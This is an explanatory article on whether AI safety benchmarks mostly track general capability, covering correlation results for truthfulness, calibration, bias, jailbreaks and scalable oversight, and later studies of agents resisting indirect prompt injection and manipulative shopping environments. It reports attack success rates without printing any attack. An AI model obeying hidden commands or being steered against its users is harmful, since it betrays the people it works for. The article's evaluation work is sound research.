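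For five models the denominator is 120. Benchmark X therefore has a correlation of 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and benchmark Y has a correlation of 1 − 84/120 = 0.3.

A buyer who knows the capability ranking learns little more from benchmark X, and a company could probably raise its score just by training a bigger model. On benchmark Y, something other than general capability determines most of the order. It could be safety training, the format of the test, or luck. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 41 would give a correlation of at least 0.3 with the capability ranking, while only five would give 0.9 or more.

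### What the 2024 study found

Ren and colleagues called correlations below 0.4 low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another in chat models. The table shows some of the results, which are for chat models unless marked as image models.

| Area | Test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
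| Ethics | ETHICS: recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Ethics | Sycophancy: not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Robustness | ANLI: questions chosen because they fooled earlier models | 0.82 |
| Robustness | AdvGLUE: typos, paraphrases and similar changes | 0.66 |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks computed from gradients | −0.28 |
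| Robustness (images) | ImageNet-A: naturally difficult photographs | 0.98 |
| Robustness (images) | PGD: small worst-case pixel changes | −0.42 |
| Calibration | Brier score | 0.96 |
| Calibration | Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.20 |
| Bias | BBQ, questions with a clear answer | 0.77 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval: decisions about people in different groups | 0.33 |
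| Dangerous knowledge | Not knowing facts useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. Within robustness, calibration and bias, the result depended heavily on which test the researchers chose.

Calibration is the clearest case, because the reason is mathematical. (For these two rows, the comparison is with accuracy on the same questions, not the capability score.) If p is the share of correct answers among those given with confidence c, the Brier score has two parts:

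$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p-c)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\right]$$

The Brier score combines calibration error with a second part that shrinks as a model becomes very accurate. Suppose one pedestrian detector is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 (lower is better). Comparing them by Brier score would make the first seem better calibrated, when it is only more accurate. The root-mean-square error uses calibration error alone. Even so, its correlation with accuracy varied from 0.20 on one set of questions to 0.48 on another, and the second figure is above the cut-off for "low".

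Robustness scores tracked capability when the benchmark tested whether a model answers awkward inputs correctly, but not when it tested whether someone can push the model into forbidden behaviour. AdvGLUE uses typos and paraphrases to alter questions from an older benchmark, GLUE. Scores on the corresponding GLUE questions already had a correlation of 0.62 with capability, so the alterations barely changed what the test measured. Detecting a pedestrian on a dark road is more like recognising the naturally difficult photographs in ImageNet-A than resisting a jailbreak, so better night-time detection may be hard to distinguish from better vision in general.

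The negative correlation for PGD, the attack that Mądry and colleagues used, needs more caution because most of the image models in that comparison were versions of four networks. They were trained to withstand changes to an image of different sizes, and this training tends to lower ordinary accuracy. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect the effect of training the same network harder against attack rather than the effect of making networks more capable.

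The two BBQ results differ because they come from two kinds of question that test different things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the ambiguous kind, in which Maria and John often go to the gym together and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a biased model may say John. In the other kind, the passage supplies the answer, so a model mainly has to read carefully. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for reporting results on this second kind as a safety result.

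### What follows from a high or low correlation

Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to move away from problems that scale is likely to solve. A high correlation between a safety property and general capability helps identify those problems, since it suggests that ordinary development will improve the property anyway. But the property still matters in the meantime. A model that repeats medical misconceptions can hurt people this year even if next year's model will repeat fewer.

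A high correlation also doesn't show that the improvement will be large enough. Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, so five models with safety scores of 40, 41, 42, 43 and 44 can have the same correlation with capability as five with scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 99. Ren and colleagues therefore also looked at how steeply safety scores rose with capability.

A strong correlation between safety scores and general capability also doesn't show that a particular technique is capabilities research. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 pedestrians by day and 45 by night. A bigger network that finds 95 by day and 60 by night has improved generally. A training method that raises the night score to 60 but leaves the day score at 90 has improved robustness in particular, even if night scores closely follow day scores across existing detectors. Testing the same model with and without the technique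 would reveal this. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers could make such comparisons the norm, but doubt that the norm would last, because early researchers on image corruption used measures that controlled for general accuracy and later ones gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks with the control built in.

A low correlation is weaker evidence still, because a test that gave random scores would also have one. It also doesn't show that a benchmark is relevant to long-term risk. Discrim-Eval, which tests for discrimination in decisions such as loans and scholarships, did about as well by this measure as the jailbreak benchmarks. Scalable oversight (supervising systems that know more than their supervisors) failed, although it is one of the subjects most closely associated with the long-term safety community. Ren and colleagues judged it by two sets of difficult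 questions that researchers use in oversight experiments, and found correlations of 0.78 and 0.89. A funder who used the correlation to find work aimed at long-term risk would have kept the discrimination test and rejected the oversight research.

Oversight researchers have a good reply to the second half of that result. A model's own score on hard science questions measures its knowledge, so a high correlation is unsurprising. The researchers want to know whether a person who can't answer the questions can get reliable answers from a model that can, and the correlation doesn't measure that.

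The test of dangerous knowledge has a strong negative correlation with capability because it is an ordinary knowledge test with its score reversed, so it measures capability about as directly as a benchmark can. Ren and colleagues nevertheless class it as safe from safetywashing, because a company can't improve its score by making a model more capable. They are right as far as publicity is concerned, but to decide whether a benchmark measures something separate from capability, one should ignore the sign, as Desai and colleagues do when they test whether a benchmark is mislabeled. The sign is useful for identifying problems that get worse as models improve, though neither the sign nor the size of the correlation can be used to infer what a researcher intended.

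### How stable are the correlations?

Even if the 26 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.3 would run from roughly −0.1 to 0.6, so many of the correlations that Ren and colleagues call low could be moderate. The models weren't independent, because eight of them belonged to a single family, Qwen 1.5, and models in a family tend to share training data and methods.

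*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on safety benchmarks for agents, shows how small samples can mislead. In an initial sample of seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour were worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. This apparent trade-off disappeared among 18 models, where the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

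They also found that a benchmark's correlation with general knowledge can depend on how it is scored. In R-Judge, one of their benchmarks, models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. The usual score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. F1 is also a poor measure of judgement here, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.69 and beaten five of the 21 models.

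The results also depend on the type of model. Ren and colleagues write that their results generally don't change much for base models, but their appendix has some large exceptions. The correlation for jailbreaks written by people was −0.31 in chat models and −0.79 in base models. For ambiguous BBQ questions, it was −0.37 in chat models and +0.31 in base models. The jailbreak result is probably due to base models not being trained to refuse, so the more capable ones give more competent harmful answers. In chat models, the correlation depends partly on how much effort each company has put into refusals.

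Another objection is that the capability score may partly measure how recent a model is. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports a first component that explains 79.4% of the variation in scores, more than in the 2024 study, but points out that a single underlying ability and several abilities that improve together over time would explain this pattern equally well. If the score does partly track recency, a safety benchmark could correlate with it because companies became better at safety training over the same years, and the correlation would wrongly suggest that scale alone produced the improvement.

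Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks tended to rank models similarly when both used a language model to grade free-form answers. This shared format predicted similarity better than whether the benchmarks were described as measuring the same thing. Most of the capability benchmarks in the 2024 study had fixed correct answers, while the jailbreak tests used graded free-form ones. This difference in format may explain some of the apparent independence of jailbreak resistance from capability. It can't explain all of it, because MT-Bench, a graded test of helpful conversation, still had a correlation of 0.79 with capability.

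### Newer models and agents

The study by Desai and colleagues is close to a replication. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 whose rankings they considered reliable. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other types of safety benchmark, although the average difference was only 0.04. BBQ accuracy, averaged over both kinds of question, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Companies still rely on BBQ, which was the only bias benchmark in the sample that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

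Desai and colleagues repeated their main analyses separately for models released before October 2024 and models released since. Eight of nine results held in both groups, and the ninth was in the same direction but less certain. The newer group includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small version of GPT-5, but none of the strongest models of 2026. Every test was a single exchange, so the study can't show whether the pattern holds for agents.

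An AI agent's capability has so far been a poor guide to how well it resists attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analyses a large public attack competition, found "minimal to no consistent correlation" between the two. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded slightly less often against more capable models, but the correlation (−0.31) could easily have arisen by chance. The square of that correlation is almost identical to the figure of 0.097 that the UK's AI Security Institute published from competition data, so the two results may not be independent.

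Agents also differ in how well they handle disturbances that aren't attacks. *AgentPerturb* (2026) measures how much of its normal score an agent loses when researchers disturb its interactions. Across ten current models, the more capable ones tended to lose less, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart on a capability index, but one model's loss was more than ten times the other's on one benchmark.

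*CAVEAT* (2026) found a much stronger link. It tests how often a shopping agent makes the best purchase when its surroundings steer it towards a worse one. With little reasoning, three sizes of GPT-5 never made the best purchase, GPT-5.5 made it 11.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 51.7% of the time. Comparisons between generations can't separate capability from newer safety training, but *CAVEAT* also varied the amount of reasoning while keeping the model the same. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 90.0%, while GPT-5.5 levelled off at about 50%.

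Extra reasoning had helped much less in the 2025 attack competition, where it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust and o3-mini hardly more robust at all. This may be because the models were older, or because the tasks were different. Seeing through a sales tactic is largely a reasoning problem, but to ignore a hidden command, an agent has to know whose instructions count. If the tasks explain the difference, the split that Ren and colleagues found in 2024 between awkward questions and jailbreaks also applies to agents.
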